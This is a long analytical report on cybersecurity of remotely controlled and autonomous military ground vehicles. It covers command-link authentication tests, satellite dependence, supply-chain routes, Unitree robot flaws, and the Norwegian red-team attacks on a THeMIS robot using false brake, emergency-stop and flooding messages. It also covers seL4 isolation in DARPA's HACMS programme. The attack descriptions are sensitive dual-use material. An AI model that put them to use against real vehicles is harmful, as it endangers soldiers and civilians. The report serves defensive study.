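The team tested NC2S with four computers, first over Wi-Fi and then with Rohde & Schwarz tactical radios between the commander and the control station. A signal's round trip took 5.5 milliseconds over Wi-Fi and between 839 and 968 milliseconds over the radios. The first connection between commander and station took 0.3 seconds over Wi-Fi and about 16 seconds over the radios.

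Adding the radios also slowed handover. Over Wi-Fi, revoking one station and connecting another took roughly 0.3 seconds, while changing the permissions of two connected stations took less than 0.1 seconds. With the radios, both methods took between about one and two seconds, so the quicker method lost most of its advantage. Rebolo and colleagues calculated these ranges from the average times of separate steps and left out the time a commander needs to decide and click.

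The link to the vehicle stayed on Wi-Fi throughout because the vehicle's status data needed about 32 kilobits per second and the radios managed about 5. The team concludes that such radios suit the traffic between commanders and stations, but that driving a vehicle needs a faster link. A Microsoft Surface computer stood in for the vehicle, so the tests measured how long messages take, but not how a moving M113 would behave. Nobody attacked the system either, so the claim that it resists forgery, replay and impersonation rests on reasoning from well-understood cryptography.

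### The station that is captured but still valid

The design is weakest against an enemy who has seized a control station that nobody has reported missing. The certificates identify machines but not their operators. Until the commander revokes the station's credential, the vehicle will carry out every order that credential allows.

Once the commander acts, revocation is quick. The published ranges imply that the order took roughly 0.6 seconds to cut off a station with the radios in the chain. A vehicle at 20 km/h would travel about 3.4 metres in that time. Noticing the loss is slower. If that takes ten minutes, the same vehicle could cover more than three kilometres.

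The enemy can also try to keep the revocation list from reaching the vehicle. In the tested layout, the commander reached the vehicle through the control stations. If the captured station were the vehicle's only contact, the list would have to pass through that station, and even a vehicle with other contacts could miss the list because of jamming. The last safeguard is then the credential's expiry time. A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use the credential, but a vehicle cut off by jamming will also soon stop obeying its rightful operator. Rebolo and colleagues recommend short lifetimes but don't propose a figure. The right one probably depends on how likely the unit is to lose a station.

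The design has other gaps, most of which the team lists as future work. The system depends on one commander's terminal, which the team assumes no enemy will compromise. It has no active defences against an attacker who floods the network with traffic. NC2S also lacks forward secrecy, which would stop an attacker from using a stolen key to recover the keys of earlier sessions. The team has yet to test the system with real vehicles and several commanders.

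### What delay costs, and whether a strict check makes it worse

A vehicle keeps moving while commands travel. At 20 km/h it covers 5.56 metres every second, and multiplying that speed by the delay gives the distance:

| Delay | Where it arises | Distance at 20 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 ms | Wi-Fi, there and back | 3 cm |
| 400 ms | Edge of the NC2S acceptance window | 2.2 m |
| 839–968 ms | Tactical radio, there and back | 4.7–5.4 m |
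| 1 s | For comparison | 5.6 m |
| 1.84 s | Slowest estimate for a handover with radio in the chain | 10.2 m |

The round-trip delay matters most to a remote driver, because the video reaches the driver late and the order to stop then has to travel back. On a link as slow as the tactical radio, a vehicle would travel about five metres between a person stepping into its path and the brakes coming on, even if the driver reacted instantly.

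The acceptance window limits how much an attacker can add to this. Someone who cannot forge orders may still be able to hold back a genuine one and release it later. With a 400-millisecond window, a vehicle at 20 km/h travels only about two metres before the delayed order expires. MAVLink's signing rules are looser. They reject any message older than the last one accepted on the same link, but on a new link they allow a message up to one minute old, by which time the same vehicle would have covered 333 metres.

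But a strict window can also reject genuine orders. Half of the radio's round trip is 420 to 484 milliseconds, so an average message would arrive just after the deadline. Yet the team lost only 1.3 per cent of messages on the worst connection. The clock comparison at the start may have corrected for the radio's usual delay, or the team may have counted messages as delivered even if they then failed the time check. It is unclear from the published description which. Correcting for the usual delay would still not be enough when the radios were overloaded, because the delay then varied by between 420 and 780 milliseconds, more than the whole window.

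On a slow radio, a 400-millisecond window would probably reject some of the rightful operator's commands, including commands to stop. An enemy could make this worse with interference that slows the link without breaking it. Widening the window to a second would save most of those commands, but the vehicle could then obey an order sent when it was 5.6 metres further back. Designers could also allow more delay for "stop" orders, which are usually harmless to obey late, than for orders to drive or fire.

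### Radio, mesh, satellite, mobile network and fibre

The choice of link decides who can interfere with it:

| Link | Reach for a ground vehicle | How an enemy or accident cuts it | How an enemy might abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct radio | A few kilometres | Jamming, hills, plants | Forged or replayed orders, if the vehicle does not authenticate |
| Mesh (radios that pass on each other's messages) | Longer, with enough relays | Jamming, loss of relays | A hostile relay that drops or diverts messages |
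| Satellite | Wherever the provider allows | The provider's decision, tree cover, rain | Access to the provider's network or to a terminal |
| Mobile network | Wherever masts work | Jamming, damaged masts | A false mast that lures the vehicle onto it |
| Fibre | The length of the cable | A snag or a cut | A tap or a device inserted in the cable |

Geometry limits radio's range. *SpaceX Starlink internet isn't fast enough for Ukraine's combat robots* cites Burukin, a Ukrainian developer, as saying that a ground-to-ground signal carries a couple of kilometres, and that a repeater on a tethered drone 150 metres up extends this to more than 40 kilometres. These are his figures for his own product. The repeater would also be an obvious target, since shooting it down could cut off every robot that relies on it.

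Fibre resists radio attack best because light in a cable does not pick up radio signals, so neither jamming nor a forged transmission can enter it. Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh note that somebody with access to the cable can still tap it or insert a device that manipulates the signal. This threat is more realistic for a ground robot than for a drone, because the robot's cable lies on the ground behind it. An unauthenticated link is therefore unsafe even over fibre.

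When a vehicle is controlled over a mobile network, every order passes through someone else's equipment. A false or badly configured mast can cause the vehicle to connect to it and force the link to use weaker encryption or none. Most research on this concerns drones, which are in view of many masts at once, so ground vehicles may be less exposed.

Many vehicles use more than one control link. The Ukrainian Kaban kit, which turns a Humvee into a remotely driven vehicle, uses Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, with radio and analogue video in reserve. It brakes automatically if all of them fail. If an operator can drive such a vehicle over any of its links, it is only as resistant to hijacking as the weakest one. Authentication between the control station and the vehicle removes that problem, whichever link carries the message.

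### Starlink and the power to switch off

Starlink has become the favoured link for Ukrainian robots beyond radio range. Sources close to Ukraine's defence ministry put the number of active terminals at up to 200,000. Russia also used the service. UNN's *Russia integrates Starlink terminals into new strike drones to bypass electronic warfare* reported in January 2026 that Ukrainian specialists had found a terminal on a downed BM-35 attack drone. Ukrainian radio expert Serhii Beskrestnov said that ground jammers could not interrupt such a link because its signal comes from above. That is one specialist's claim, but both armies' eagerness to use Starlink suggests that it resists jamming well.

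It is worse at carrying video for driving. According to the Ukrainian entrepreneur Andriy Dovbenko, a terminal on a ground robot may get as little as 10 megabits per second, and the poor picture limits robots to about 10 km/h. At that speed a robot needs up to two hours to cross the 20-kilometre zone where drones search for targets. He would like robots to reach at least 20 km/h.

The greater weakness is that a third party controls the service. In early 2026 Ukraine asked SpaceX's owner, Elon Musk, to stop the Russian drones, and within a week terminals in Ukraine lost their connection when moving faster than 72 km/h, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Starlink* (2026), a Greek report based on the Ukrainian outlet Oboronka. Hindustan Times' *Is US limiting Starlink in Ukraine?* reports that Musk identified Russia's black-market terminals by serial number.

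The same power then affected Ukraine. On the night of 14 October 2026, drone crews using Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began losing contact with their aircraft after somebody capped the terminals' speed at 160 km/h without warning. Units lost drones worth millions of dollars and cancelled many missions before the cap ended a week later. Mediafax's *Starlink, „coloana vertebrală” a armatei ucrainene*, citing the BBC, reports that Musk said the US government owns Starshield and sets its limits. Experts told the BBC that Ukraine has no quick replacement.

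Ground robots move far too slowly to reach either speed limit, but switching off the terminals would stop them all at once. This is a common-cause failure, in which a single event defeats many safeguards, and a backup link helps only if it does not depend on the same company. But if the vehicle authenticates orders from its own control station, whoever runs the satellites can block the operator's orders but not forge them.

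### The second link, from tank to drone

An attacker could also target the link between a vehicle and the drones it commands. These machines share positions and tasks, so an attacker who impersonates the leader or invents extra members of the group can mislead the rest. Jamming can break up a formation, and interfering with the group's clocks can make its members act out of step. Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh draw these cases from research mostly on groups of drones, so it is uncertain how well they apply to a tank with a handful of drones.

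Delay is also a bigger problem in the air. A drone flying at 72 km/h covers 8 metres in 400 milliseconds and 20 metres in a second. If an operator commands the drone through an uncrewed vehicle, the delays of both links add up.

An attacker who takes over a tank's computers holds valid keys for its drones, which will obey the attacker as they would obey a captured ground station. Credentials like those in NC2S could limit the damage by letting the tank send drones to look at an area but not order an attack, and by expiring when the mission ends. Nobody has published a test of such limits between a tank and its drones.

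The U.S. Army has put speed ahead of these concerns in its rules for small drones. Its *Department of the Army Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Cybersecurity Interim Guidance* (2026), a memo of 29 January, lets units operate drones of up to 55 pounds (25 kilograms) without a formal cybersecurity authorisation, as long as neither the drone nor its controller connects to the military network. The memo acknowledges that buying networked drones in large numbers "will require the Army to assume more cybersecurity risk".

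Keeping a drone off the military network protects the network, but it doesn't stop a nearby enemy from sending the drone false commands. The memo leaves it to commanders to ensure that the drones' data is protected. The exemption would not cover a tank that is on the network, so its drones would need formal approval.

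## How could an attacker get into the vehicle's electronics, and what could they do there?

Authentication on the control link keeps outsiders from sending commands, but it offers little protection once an attacker controls a computer inside the vehicle, because the other computers are set up to act on its messages. Norwegian military researchers tested this on one of their own tracked robots. From a single computer on its internal network, they stopped the vehicle, shut down its generator and froze the operator's video. They gave themselves that access, whereas a real attacker would first have to find a way in.

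### Ways in

An attacker can reach the largest number of vehicles through their suppliers. Csenkey and Rapin (2024), in *Power and Tension*, cite Volkswagen's 2020 estimate that up to 50 outside companies had written 90 per cent of the code in its vehicles. They warn that hackers who break into one small software firm could plant malicious code in an update meant for thousands of vehicles. A vehicle that checks the supplier's digital signature would still accept the update if the attacker altered the software before the supplier signed it. Armed robots built from commercial parts have the same problem. The six companies that put together a hunter-killer robot in under a week can't have had much time to examine each other's code.

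An attacker could avoid the radio link by infecting a maintenance laptop. Mechanics plug these laptops into a vehicle's internal network to read fault reports and install software, and they use the same laptop on many vehicles. A laptop infected at a depot could pass malicious code to each vehicle it is plugged into.

An attacker could also get into electric and hybrid vehicles through charging equipment, because modern chargers contain computers and exchange data with the vehicle. Csenkey and Rapin mention plans for a hybrid Stryker and, in the longer term, a hybrid Abrams tank.

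Before a mission, a unit also loads maps, routes and secret keys onto the vehicle. A false map could send the vehicle to the wrong place even if all its software worked correctly. A deliberately corrupted file might do more harm by triggering a bug in the program that reads it. Recognition software can also arrive compromised if someone tampered with its training images.

Interchangeable payloads give attackers another way in, because each new device may connect to the vehicle's internal network. An army could test the basic vehicle thoroughly and then attach a camera from a company it has never checked.

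Finally, an enemy who captures a vehicle has time to take it apart and look for secret keys. Studying it may also reveal flaws shared by every vehicle of that model. Even if the owner recovers a vehicle after only a few hours out of sight, someone may have changed its software.

There appears to be no public case of an enemy using any of these routes to take over an armed ground vehicle. Csenkey and Rapin think that full remote control of the kind shown on the Jeep is less likely than simpler sabotage, such as blocking the ignition of many vehicles, because full control takes a lot of time and skill and depends on finding particular flaws. French troops practised for something similar in early 2024, when the DEFNET exercise simulated a cyberattack that disabled the onboard systems of a Griffon, an armoured troop carrier. The exercise shows that French planners consider such an attack plausible,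 but it did not require anyone to break into a real Griffon.

### Unitree: weaknesses that came with the robot

The best-documented recent examples come from Unitree, a Chinese company that sells robot dogs and humanoid robots. Security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found that its Go1 robot dog contained an undocumented remote-access service that started whenever the robot did. AHA!, a group that publishes security flaws, reported in *CVE-2025-2894* (2025) that anyone with a valid key could take complete control of the robot and use it to enter the network it was connected to.

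Unitree received a first warning about a suspected hidden access route in December 2023 but cancelled the known key only in March 2025, two days after the researchers published their findings. The service remained, so AHA! advised owners to disable it in case Unitree issued another key. AHA! tentatively rated the flaw at 6.1 out of 10, below the 9.3 for MAVLink's missing default protection, because an attacker needed a key to exploit it.

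John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House of Representatives' committee on China, called the service "an intentional and dangerous breach of our national security", according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025). Unitree replied that its newer models had a more secure version and were unaffected. The researchers' evidence shows that the access existed, but not why. For an army deciding whether to buy such a robot, the motive matters less than the fact that someone else had access to it.

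In September 2025 Makris and Finisterre disclosed a different flaw in Unitree's newer robots, in the Bluetooth function that owners use to connect them to Wi-Fi. It affected two robot dogs, the Go2 and B2, and two humanoids, the G1 and H1. An attacker within Bluetooth range could gain full control of the robot's computer. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports the researchers' warning that an infected robot could infect others nearby without any human help. Their published demonstration only restarted a robot.

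The underlying mistake was that all the robots shared the same built-in secret keys, so a key extracted from one worked on the rest. Makris and Finisterre had contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped answering in July. On 29 September, nine days after the flaw became public, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would distribute them soon. Police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing a Go2 at the time. Makris said he had tried to warn them and they had ignored him.

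A third set of findings concerns data. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, recorded ten minutes of network traffic from a G1 and found that it sent a status report to servers abroad every five minutes without notifying its user. The reports included battery readings, joint movements and a list of active services. The paper also describes the robot as a surveillance device that could transmit sound, video and maps of its surroundings, but the limited inspection could not confirm that such recordings left the robot.

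Víctor Mayoral-Vilches founded Alias Robotics, a robot-security company, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. Even so, he and his co-authors call the G1's security the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot. That is hard to reconcile with the shared keys, but if they are right, buyers should expect other commercial robots to be less secure.

Unitree's robots are relevant because their parts exchange messages in much the same way as the parts of some military robots. They weigh far less than a tank, though, and none of the tests involved a weapon. The G1's internal messages were unencrypted, and anyone on the same local network could listen to them.

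### New rules on foreign robots

In July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission, whose approval most wireless devices need before sale, barred approval of new foreign-made ground robots. The FCC's notice (2026) quotes a finding by several government agencies that hostile actors could "remotely commandeer" such robots or use them to spy on Americans. The agencies cited the Go1 service and the Bluetooth flaw as evidence, according to The Hacker News' *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Produced Robots and Power Inverters Over Cyber Risks* (2026).

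The rule covers mobile robots above 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) with sensors, a network connection and control software. It excludes several categories, including connected road vehicles. It does not affect robots that people already own or models that the FCC has already approved, and manufacturers can keep issuing security updates for approved models until at least January 2029. It also does not affect federal government purchases, so it does not stop the US Army from buying a foreign robot.

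It also does not examine how secure a robot is. Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List* (2026) explains that a robot avoids the "foreign-produced" label if its maker builds it in the United States and American components account for more than 65 per cent of the cost of its parts, a threshold that rises to 75 per cent in 2029. A cheap foreign radio module would hardly affect that percentage, but it could be the part that an attacker uses. American-made equipment can have weak security too, as GAO found in the US military's weapons.

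Robots from allied countries formally face the same restriction as Chinese ones. But the FCC is likely to exempt many suppliers from outside China, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration bans new Chinese humanoid robots, to protect US AI build-out*. Unitree seems unlikely to get an exemption, since the Pentagon recently added it to a list of companies it accuses of ties to China's military.

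FDD (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, describes a bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Schumer introduced in March 2026. It would bar agencies from spending federal money on ground robots, including wheeled and tracked ones, from companies under the jurisdiction of a foreign adversary. The bill, the U.S. Congress' *American Security Robotics Act of 2026* (2026), would also bar agencies from operating these robots.

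Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that the House of Representatives separately passed a defence bill that would stop the Pentagon from buying, leasing or operating humanoid robots linked to countries such as China, Russia and Iran. The ban would not cover a tracked robot with a machine gun, because it is not a humanoid. House and Senate negotiators were still working on a final text when Defense Daily published *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

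Some lawmakers are also looking at individual parts. In October 2026 Representative Sheri Biggs introduced bills on advanced robotics and on cellular modules, the components that connect a device to a mobile network. According to Bergeson & Campbell's *House Bills Targeting Chinese Technology In U.S. Defense Systems Would Address Biotechnology* (2026), the bills aim to assess the threat from foreign adversaries and develop strategies against it. Examining individual parts suits the supply-chain problem better than labelling the whole robot, though the bills are only proposals.

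### Why a trusted part's false message is obeyed

In cars and many heavier vehicles, the control units for the engine, brakes and other equipment share a data bus, a set of wires that carries each message to every unit. The most common type is the Controller Area Network, or CAN bus. A basic CAN message has a label for its content, such as engine speed, but no proof of who sent it. Engineers developed the system in the 1980s, when an outsider could reach the wires only by opening the vehicle. Once a part with an internet connection shares the bus, as in the Jeep, an attacker who controls that part can send messages that appear to come from other parts.

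Many robots add a more flexible system on top called the Robot Operating System (ROS), a free collection of software that lets a robot's programs exchange messages. Each program is a "node", and messages travel on named channels called "topics". When a node publishes a message to a topic, every node that subscribes to that topic receives it. For example, the driving software might publish orders to a brake topic, and the computer that operates the brakes would subscribe to that topic and carry out whatever arrives.

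This publish-and-subscribe design makes it easy to add a sensor or replace a program, because senders and receivers do not need to know each other's identity. That is also convenient for an attacker. The original version, ROS 1, does not encrypt its messages, and its designers did not build it with security in mind. ROS 2 can check each node's identity, limit which topics it may use and encrypt its messages, but the owner has to switch these features on.

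Even with all the checks on, a compromised component can send false messages on the topics it normally uses. If an attacker controls the driving software, an order to release the brakes comes from the correct node, with the correct key, on a topic that node may publish to. The receiver would need some other reason to reject the order, such as a sensor reading that contradicts it. A captured control station poses the same problem on the radio link.

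Falsifying a vehicle's measurements can help an attacker as much as sending it false orders. Wu and Rodriguez (2026), in *A Mission-Centric Cyber-Resilience Benchmark*, simulated an electrified combat vehicle on "silent watch", standing still with its engine off and running its sensors and radios from a battery. Its energy controller normally cuts less important equipment, such as climate control, when the battery runs low. The simulated attacker made the battery's charge appear 50 percentage points higher than it was, so the controller kept that equipment running too long and the vehicle had to end its 45-minute watch after 42.9 minutes.

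Despite the large false reading, the watch was only two minutes shorter. This was partly because the simulated controller also reduced the load when the battery's voltage fell, and the attacker had left the voltage reading alone. Wu and Rodriguez also found that an attacker has to choose between stealth and effect, since errors below about four percentage points escaped their detector but shortened the watch by less than 2 per cent. They used illustrative figures for a crewed vehicle, so the exact numbers do not describe any real tank, and they did not model how the attacker gained access.

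### The Norwegian experiment

The most detailed public test on a real military ground robot comes from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI). In *Towards data-driven autonomous cyber defence for military unmanned vehicles*, Kaasen, Grov and colleagues attacked FFI's own THeMIS, a vehicle made by Milrem Robotics that FFI calls Tor. It has electric motors, a battery, a diesel generator and a top speed of 20 km/h. A person can drive it with a handheld controller, and FFI had added cameras, a laser scanner and software for autonomous driving.

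Tor has two main computers. Milrem's computer controls the motors, brakes and generator, and only Milrem can change its settings. FFI's computer runs the sensors and the autonomous driving software, and sends drive commands to Milrem's. The two computers communicate through ROS 2, but much of FFI's software uses the older ROS 1, so a "bridge" program translates between the two versions.

The team assumed that an adversary had already compromised one component on board, because a supplier's part may be malicious before the mission begins, and defences against outsiders will not help in that case. An autonomous vehicle may also be out of contact when the attack starts, with nobody available to respond. The team's longer-term goal is on-board software that detects and handles such attacks.

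They drew up a catalogue of 16 attacks in four groups:

- Denial of service, which floods the vehicle's network with useless traffic.
- Topic hijacking, in which the compromised component publishes false messages, for example to the brakes, generator, cooling system or emergency stop.
- Tampering with the files that set up the ROS network at start-up, including the time limits after which the vehicle reacts to missing messages.
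- Miscellaneous attacks, such as disturbing the clocks that synchronise the sensors, using up computing power, or switching off the mode that keeps the vehicle still while it charges.

The team tried five of the 16 attacks on Tor itself. It tested them in a simulator first, partly because some of the attacks could break the real vehicle.

| Attack | In the simulator | On the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
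| Flooding the network | Long delays made the vehicle uncontrollable until the attack ended | The operator's video froze and status data stopped; both came back when the attack ended |
| Flooding with ROS messages | No particular effect | The lights went on and off, but the operator kept control |
| False generator messages | The high-voltage system shut down, and the generator later got stuck while warming up | The generator shut down and restarted over and over until the attack ended |
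| False emergency stop | The vehicle stopped and FFI's control program ceased communicating | The vehicle stopped at once, and the operator had to reset it before driving on |
| False brake messages | The attacker could apply or release the brakes | The vehicle stopped at once and ignored drive commands |

The frozen video may be the most dangerous of these results for a remote driver, because the screen kept showing the last picture and an operator could mistake it for the view from a stopped vehicle. Before the connection failed, the delay reached 1.7 seconds, in which Tor would travel more than nine metres at top speed. The network tests also caused side effects that the team had never seen and that required a restart.

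The researchers stopped the generator attack before the repeated switching could cause physical damage, and nothing in their account indicates that the vehicle would have protected itself. During the brake attack in the simulator, FFI's control program did not detect the false messages and kept sending orders to drive, so an operator could see that the vehicle was not moving without learning why.

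### Which safeguards held

The researchers worried that the motors might strain against the locked brakes and damage them, but their test showed that Milrem's software ignored drive commands while the brakes were on. After the false emergency stop, Tor also stayed still until the operator deliberately reset it.

These safeguards limit accidents, but they also help an attacker who only wants to stop the vehicle. Anyone who can trigger the emergency stop can leave the vehicle standing in the open, where a drone can destroy it. The safeguards did less against attacks that make the vehicle move. Kaasen and colleagues report that false messages could still release the brakes, which might let the vehicle move out of control, and they expect that more refined attacks could get around the protections they saw.

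The team did not try sending false drive commands, although these are in the catalogue. They also did not try the "emergency mode" that overrides the emergency stop. Their results therefore show that an attacker could disable the vehicle, and possibly let it roll, but not that they could drive it where they chose. False drive commands might well have worked, because Milrem's computer routinely receives drive orders from FFI's. But they could have clashed with the genuine orders, and only a test would show which the vehicle would follow.

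### What the experiment proves about other vehicles

The experiment showed that access to the internal network of at least one real military vehicle was enough to stop the vehicle, cut its power supply and blind its operator. The team described the attacks as fairly simple. The results support the general worry about connected parts and fit the Pentagon's finding that adversaries had degraded some functions of the Stryker Dragoon.

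Kaasen and colleagues did not examine how an adversary would compromise a component, so their work does not show how likely such an attack is. They connected a separate computer directly to Tor's internal network, which is roughly the access that a mechanic's laptop or an added payload would have. An enemy working by radio from several kilometres away would have to gain that access first.

The other major limitation is that the ROS 2 security features were off. Milrem's software restrictions prevented the team from turning them on, so the vehicle's owner depended on the manufacturer for a basic protection. With the features on, the extra computer would have had trouble joining the network. The researchers argue that most of their attacks would still work from a component that already holds valid keys, and that flooding the network would work just as well, but they say they still have to test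 this.

Their argument is convincing for the computer that sends drive commands, which needs permission to control the vehicle. It is weaker for a camera, since a well-configured system would not need to let a camera publish brake orders. What an attacker can do with one compromised part therefore depends heavily on which part it is and how the owner has set the permissions. Encryption and authentication also take time, and the team warns that the delay may be too long for some critical messages.

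Tor was also a single research vehicle with FFI's own additions, and Milrem may have changed its product since the paper appeared in 2022. Kaasen and colleagues mention no weapon on Tor, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether a compromised component could aim or fire a gun.

Tests on other vehicles would show how common these weaknesses are. Mississippi State University is working with US Army organisations and several companies to try cyberattacks on multiple sets of autonomous driving software with military uses. One intended outcome is a catalogue of vulnerable components, but the project description from the university's vehicle research centre (CAVS), *Understanding And Preparing For Cyber Threats To Uncrewed Vehicle Systems*, gives no test results.

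## Can one compromised part be kept from controlling the rest?

On the Norwegian robot, a single computer on the internal network could stop the vehicle because the other parts acted on whatever it sent. Engineers can reduce this danger by isolating the parts from one another, by monitoring the internal traffic for signs of an attack, or by letting the vehicle respond to an attack without its operator. The evidence is strongest for isolation. A professional red team that already controlled a helicopter's camera software could not reach the flight controls from there.

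### How isolation works

On an ordinary computer, the kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps programs out of each other's memory and devices. A kernel such as Linux has millions of lines of code, and one mistake can let a compromised program take over the whole machine. A separation kernel is much smaller and divides the computer into partitions. A program in one partition can reach another only through channels that the designers set up.

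The idea spread in aviation in the 1990s, when aircraft makers began running many functions on shared computers to save weight and power. On these computers, a fault in one function, such as passenger entertainment, must not affect the others. *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) explains that the security functions must also be small and simple enough for a mathematical proof.

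Such a proof covers every possible input, while a test covers only the inputs that somebody tried. The best-known proven kernel is seL4, which has about 10,000 lines of code. Its developers wrote an exact specification of what the kernel may do and then proved, with a computer checking each step, that

behaviours(code) ⊆ behaviours(specification)

This means the code never does anything the specification does not allow, so any security property that holds for everything the specification allows also holds for the code.

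A program on seL4 can use an object, such as a block of memory, only if it holds a "capability", a kind of key that specifies what the program may do with that object. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick, Kuz and colleagues, 2018) describes proofs that no program can gain more authority than the designers' plan gives it, or change data without permission. A compromised camera program without a capability for the brake software could not send that software an order, even if both ran on the same computer.

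### The helicopter test

DARPA tested this approach from 2012 to 2017 in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). Its two aircraft were a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly with or without pilots.

The red team began by attacking the unmodified aircraft. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, report that the team connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and then controlled the drone. On the Little Bird, the team gained enough access to crash the helicopter or divert it anywhere. Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune to attack, according to DARPA's *HACMS*.

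The Little Bird had a flight computer and a separate mission computer that handled the camera and the link to the ground. The mission computer ran one large program on Linux, so an attacker who broke into any part of it had access to all of it. Boeing's engineers first moved this program into a virtual machine, a simulated computer, running on seL4. That step added no security, but it let them split the program into several isolated pieces. They then rewrote the most critical pieces, such as communication and encryption, in a language that rules out many common bugs. The camera software stayed on ordinary Linux in its own partition, and the engineers assumed an attacker could break into it.

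DARPA says the red team attacked the modified helicopter for six weeks without success. The team was then given full control of the camera partition and had all the code and documentation, but it still could not break out or disturb anything outside the partition.

In February 2017 they repeated the attack during a flight in Arizona with test pilots on board. They also used a virus on a USB stick plugged in during maintenance. Klein and colleagues report that the attack compromised some subsystems but did not affect the safe operation of the aircraft. A ground robot could be attacked in similar ways, through an untested payload or an infected maintenance laptop.

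Few defences have passed such a demanding test. A real enemy would rarely start with the source code and some access to the onboard system. In August 2021 DARPA also invited hackers at the DEF CON security conference to attack the quadcopter, and they failed too, according to Gernot Heiser (2021), one of seL4's developers. DARPA (2025) still maintained that nobody had hacked the system.

Draper Laboratory led the red team, and its final report, *The Fracture Project* (2017), is more cautious. It credits HACMS with "an unprecedented level of security" against many important kinds of attack, but adds that vulnerabilities remained at the end and that the programme had ruled some early findings out of scope. Draper left the details to separate assessment reports, so its summary does not show how serious the remaining flaws were.

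### Ground vehicles, and use since the test

HACMS also had two ground vehicles. *SMACCM*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, an Australian research group that worked on seL4, lists them as the US Army's GVR-Bot, a research robot, and a self-driving Heavy Equipment Transporter, the type of truck that hauls tanks. In both, software based on seL4 replaced existing systems or ran alongside them. DARPA mentions that red-team hackers analysed the transporter, but reports no results comparable to the helicopter's. There is therefore much less evidence for isolation on ground vehicles than on the helicopter, and none of it involves a weapon.

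DARPA says it has since applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, September 2025) describes work by Collins Aerospace to put seL4 into a mission computer for small uncrewed aircraft. This was still development work eight years after the helicopter flight. By late 2026, no army appears to have announced an armed ground vehicle in service that relies on a proven kernel to contain a compromised part.

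Cost may be one reason. *The seL4 Microkernel* (2024), a paper on ground vehicle electronics, warns that seL4 lacks many functions developers consider necessary, and that formally proving the software that supplies them can be prohibitively expensive. Klein and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that developers can build secure systems on seL4 for less than the cost of traditional testing.

Both claims can be true because HACMS did not try to formally verify most of its code. The kernel confined the helicopter's camera software, which was left unchanged. But someone still had to take the mission software apart and decide where to put the boundaries. A vehicle's owner cannot do that alone if the manufacturer controls access to the software, as Milrem did on the Norwegian robot.

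### What a proof leaves out

A proof shows that the code matches its specification, so it does not catch mistakes in the specification. The HACMS researchers proved that their quadcopter drops any message that is malformed or lacks authentication. But *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that the quadcopter will still accept a harmful message if it is correctly formed and the rules allow it. Draper's testers found a replay attack by hand in software written in the programme's own bug-resistant language. The language prevented memory errors but did not guarantee that the software would recognise when an order was old.

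Proofs also depend on the hardware being correct, which HACMS assumed. HACMS also left out attacks that require physical access to the vehicle, a large omission for a robot that an enemy may capture. seL4's proofs do not cover timing channels, through which one program can learn about another from how long operations take.

The HACMS researchers proved that the quadcopter would eventually act on every genuine order that reached it, but jamming the radio link can still stop orders from arriving, and no proof can prevent that.

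A similar problem can occur inside the vehicle. *Split, Send, Reassemble* (van Glabbeek and Höfner, 2017) explains that a hostile part on a shared data bus could send a constant stream of high-priority messages and crowd out the others. A gateway between the untrusted part and the bus can prevent this. Without one, isolating the programs on each computer would not stop a flood like the one that froze the Norwegian operator's video.

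Neural networks are probably the hardest case. A proof of correctness needs an exact statement of what the software should do, and nobody has a complete mathematical definition of what a tank looks like in a camera image. Isolation can keep a faulty or compromised network from reaching fire control, but a network that drives the vehicle needs access to the steering.

The Little Bird had a simpler version of this problem. Its camera could lock on to a point on the ground and guide the aircraft into an orbit around it, according to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017). The camera partition therefore needed a channel to the mission software, which checked the data before using it. A similar check on a ground vehicle could reject dangerously sharp turns, but it would accept a plausible order to take the wrong track.

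### Detecting an attack on the vehicle's network

Isolation does not stop a compromised part from misusing a channel that it needs for its normal work, but detection could help. The US Army has tried detection on a tank. Many American military systems use a data bus called MIL-STD-1553, which dates from the 1970s. The Bus Defender, a device from Peraton Labs, monitors that bus and records and blocks suspicious activity.

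An Army article on DVIDS, the US military's media service, says the device met all its performance requirements in trials in January 2019 and August 2020. In September 2021 testers at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona launched the same simulated attacks on a vehicle's bus from various distances, first without the device and then with it. The Army says the device defeated the attacks while the vehicle kept working fully. The War Zone identifies the vehicle as an M1A2 Abrams.

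Running the attacks with and without the device was sensible because it showed what they could do to an unprotected tank. But the Army did not disclose what the attacks were or publish how often the device missed attacks or raised false alarms. Peraton and the tank's manufacturer, General Dynamics, took part as partners. The result does not show whether the device would stop an attack its developers had not prepared for.

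*New Cyber Algorithm Shuts Down Malicious Robotic Attacks*, in Mobility Engineering Technology, describes an Australian and American team's tests on a ground robot. The article calls the robot both GVT-BOT and GVR-BOT, and it is apparently the Army model that HACMS used. The team ran a man-in-the-middle attack, in which an attacker intercepts messages between two parties and can replace them. The false traffic overwrote the robot's guidance data, so the robot stopped responding to genuine commands.

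Fendy Santoso and Anthony Finn turned recorded network traffic into images and trained a neural network to distinguish normal traffic from an attack. They reported a success rate of 99 per cent and a false-alarm rate below 2 per cent. The network had learned to recognise only one kind of attack, so these figures do not show how well it would detect others. Authentication between the robot's parts might also have prevented this attack without detection.

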